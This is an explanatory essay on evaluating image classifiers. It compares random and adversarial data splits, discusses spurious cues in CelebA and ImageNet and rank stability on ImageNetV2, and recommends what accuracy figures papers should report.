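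Near-duplicates are a concern with random splits because, as Larson and Shah point out, a model can score well by interpolating between training examples that resemble the test examples. But recognising people from the training set probably isn't the main reason for the 94% accuracy on CelebA, since Liu and colleagues' system did as well on blond hair when no person appeared in both the training and test sets.

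The adversarial split usually puts near-duplicates in the same half, because two almost identical photographs have the same hair label and nearly the same output from the untrained network. This removes some of the help a network gets from training on near-copies of test images. But if the test half keeps the dataset's usual share of blond people, losing that help can't explain why the CelebA networks did worse than always answering "not blond", and they must have relied on something misleading.

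On ImageNet, 29% accuracy is far above chance, so the loss of near-duplicates could account for part of the drop. Comparing the adversarial split with a random split that also keeps near-duplicates on the same side would help test this. Larson and Shah's library includes a method for making such random splits.

The third claim follows from the argument about the adversarial training half. Readers often take a random-split score as evidence for a broader claim than average accuracy, such as "this network recognises blond hair".

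### What else is known about the two benchmarks

CelebA illustrates the narrower question without a special split. Blond men make up 0.85% of the official training images. If the test set has the same share, a network that misclassified every blond man and no one else would score 99.15%. A network that scores 94% could therefore be right about all of the blond men or none of them.

Bao and Barzilay's worst-group accuracy of 41.1% is close to the 42% on the adversarial split, but the two numbers measure different things. The 41.1% is accuracy on one small group, blond men, after ordinary training, while the 42% is accuracy on half of the photographs, most of which show people who aren't blond, after training on the other half. The worst-group figure is also much less precise, with a standard error of nearly 4 points, because the official test set contains about 170 blond men.

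*Spawrious* (2023), which introduced the dog-breed dataset, lists CelebA hair colour classification as an existing task with a spurious cue and mentions ImageNet's backgrounds as a more complex real-world case. CelebA has a "male" label for every photograph, so anyone can compute accuracy by gender. ImageNet's labels give only the class, so comparing accuracy on, for example, fish in water and fish in a person's hands requires annotating the pictures first.

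The rebuilt ImageNet test set from 2019 is often called ImageNetV2. On its images, the best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. For top-1 accuracy, they fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percentage points. A network with 59% on the original images would get about 45% on the new ones, a drop of 14 points. The adversarial split lowers accuracy by about twice as much, using only images from the original collection.

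The drops also have different causes. The adversarial split changes the rule a network learns, while ImageNetV2 only tests an already trained network on different images.

### Do the rankings survive?

The stable rankings on ImageNetV2 support the usual defence of benchmarks, that they rank models reliably. AlexNet, for example, ranked 64th on both the old and the new test images. The few changes in rank were mostly between models with nearly equal accuracy. The models ranked first and fourth on the original images were 0.4 points apart. On the new images, both scored 72.2%, and they ranked third and first respectively.

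Rankings can be stable because the new test images preserve the same cues. Suppose model A relies heavily on the background. It gets 98% when the background fits the object and 40% when it doesn't, while model B gets 92% and 80%. If c is the share of images with a misleading background, A's lead in percentage points is

6 × (1 − c) − 40 × c = 6 − 46c

A ranks higher as long as c is below 13%, so it will come out as the better model on any number of new test sets where 5% or 10% of the images have misleading backgrounds.

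On CelebA, the group of exceptions is so small that it can hardly affect the ranking. A model that gains one point on everyone except blond men would rank higher on average accuracy even if it got every blond man wrong, because it would have to lose 117 points on them to fall behind.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for reversals of this kind in test sets from new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and other unfamiliar sources. For each dataset, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which test images each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, gives every image a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

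corr(accuracy on familiar images, weighted accuracy on new images) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

The first term is the correlation across models, calculated after a standard rescaling of the accuracies. The second keeps the selection close to a chosen size S. A strongly negative correlation means that models that do better on familiar images tend to do worse on the selected ones. The table gives the largest selections with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

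| Dataset | Models trained | Images selected | Images in the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 1,800 | 55,000 | 71,433 |
| Cancer tissue, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 | 146,722 |
| Wildlife photographs, new location | 2,980 | 1,500 | 6,122 |
| Everyday objects, from a different dataset | 4,200 | 800 | 2,656 |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 2,804 | 250 | 3,929 |

On the full set of chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86, so models that did better on familiar hospitals also tended to do better on the new one. On the selected 77% of the images, it was −0.60. The selection had about the same share of healthy patients as the full set but a larger share with a certain group of lung-lining conditions (68% compared with 61%). The sketches show that large reversals don't exist in every dataset.

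A search over tens of thousands of images might find almost any pattern it is designed to find, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested each selection on models that had not been used to make it. Random selections kept the positive correlation. Selecting the images that most models got wrong gave a correlation near zero, which is what random label errors would produce, so hard or mislabelled images alone don't explain the reversal. The effect was weaker but still present when they selected images using one family of architectures and tested the selection on another.

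The images were not held out, however, so the result describes those X-rays and doesn't prove that a similar share of the hospital's next patients would reverse the ranking. Salaudeen and colleagues also worded their conclusion more cautiously in the published version, writing that the positive correlation "can be" a result of averaging over different kinds of images. They did not test CelebA or ImageNet. Vision-language models that had not trained on these datasets showed positive correlations even on the selected images, but those images were no less similar to the models' training data than the others were, so this isn't evidence that the models avoid spurious cues.

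A ranking that holds on average could also mean that the cue keeps working in new hospitals and so may not be spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the average can still hide a group for whom the cue fails. Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on whether someone will use the model on that group.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a change of data reveals reliance on spurious cues. When those conditions hold, higher accuracy on familiar data no longer goes with higher accuracy on new data. The two still rise together in most of the leading datasets they checked, so these datasets don't test for reliance on spurious cues. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic. In Stanford HAI's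 *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes the common assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that, even among benchmarks that do contain spurious cues, the best methods on one often did badly on another. They recommend choosing the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

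Choosing a model for such data is also hard when the cue has to be guessed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared corrected models on a medical dataset called Follicles. With correct cue labels, the model with the highest validation score also did best on the test set, although models with similar validation scores differed noticeably there. Choosing by validation score was no better than choosing at random when the cue labels came from an automatic method. That method may have found a different cue, possibly follicle size.

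An adversarial split can change the gap between two models without changing which one is more accurate. On scanned documents, LayoutLMv3 led ResNet-50 by 4.3 points on Larson and Shah's random split and by 13.7 points on their split that held out whole clusters. Someone deciding whether the better model is worth its extra cost would want both numbers.

### Which split should researchers use?

Language processing researchers have argued about this more openly than image researchers. Larson and Shah summarise the two main positions. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) showed that a single fixed split can produce misleading rankings and recommended repeated random splits. Søgaard and colleagues (2021) replied that random splits are too easy. They proposed splits that make the training and test sets as different as possible, and splits based on simple rules, such as testing on the longest sentences.

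The two positions address different kinds of uncertainty. Repeated random splits show how much of a small difference between models is due to chance, which matters most for small test sets and near-ties, such as the top models on ImageNet. But a thousand random splits of CelebA would all give about 94%, because random sampling practically never produces an adversarial split. Averaging them would give a more precise estimate of accuracy on random splits, but wouldn't show how far accuracy drops on an adversarial one.

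An adversarial split measures accuracy when one particular pattern reverses, but not how likely that reversal is. Another split of the same data may give a very different score. The random split is still needed, because without its 94% we wouldn't know that 42% was low for this task.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and concluded that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The conclusion is notable because Søgaard had argued against random splits as the default five years earlier. It fits the evidence from images. A company that will sort photographs from the same source as its training data should care most about the random-split score. Someone choosing a learning algorithm for data with unknown cues should also look at adversarial scores.

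### What to report

A paper that presents a classifier's accuracy could give readers most of what they need in four items:

- **The random-split score**, with its spread over several splits and training runs.
- **Several adversarial scores**, from different splitting tasks. Each task gives two splits, and if both scores are low, the test images can't simply be harder than the training images.
- **The splitting tasks**, including how the researchers made them and whether they chose them before seeing any scores. One bit per image is enough to publish a task exactly, which comes to about 25 kilobytes for the whole of CelebA.
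- **A majority-class baseline** for each test set, which is the score from always giving the most common training label.

Several splitting tasks are necessary because each one tests only one pattern. Tasks from untrained networks tend to resemble one another, so ten of them provide fewer than ten independent checks. Larson and Shah also recommend using more than one splitting method, because the method that produces the hardest split differs between datasets.

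Two more scores would help readers interpret a drop, and neither requires new data. The first is the accuracy of the network trained on the adversarial split, measured on a few images held out from its training half. If this accuracy is high, the network learned a rule that extends to new images and fails only when the pattern reverses. The second is the accuracy of the network trained on a random split, measured on the adversarial split's test images. This shows how much harder those images are.

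Dhar and colleagues found that few papers on evaluation deal with reporting (17 of the 192 from language-processing venues and 7 of the 65 from elsewhere). One remedy they list is publishing the result for every test image. A reader could then calculate the accuracy for blond men, or any other group the original researchers had not thought to check.
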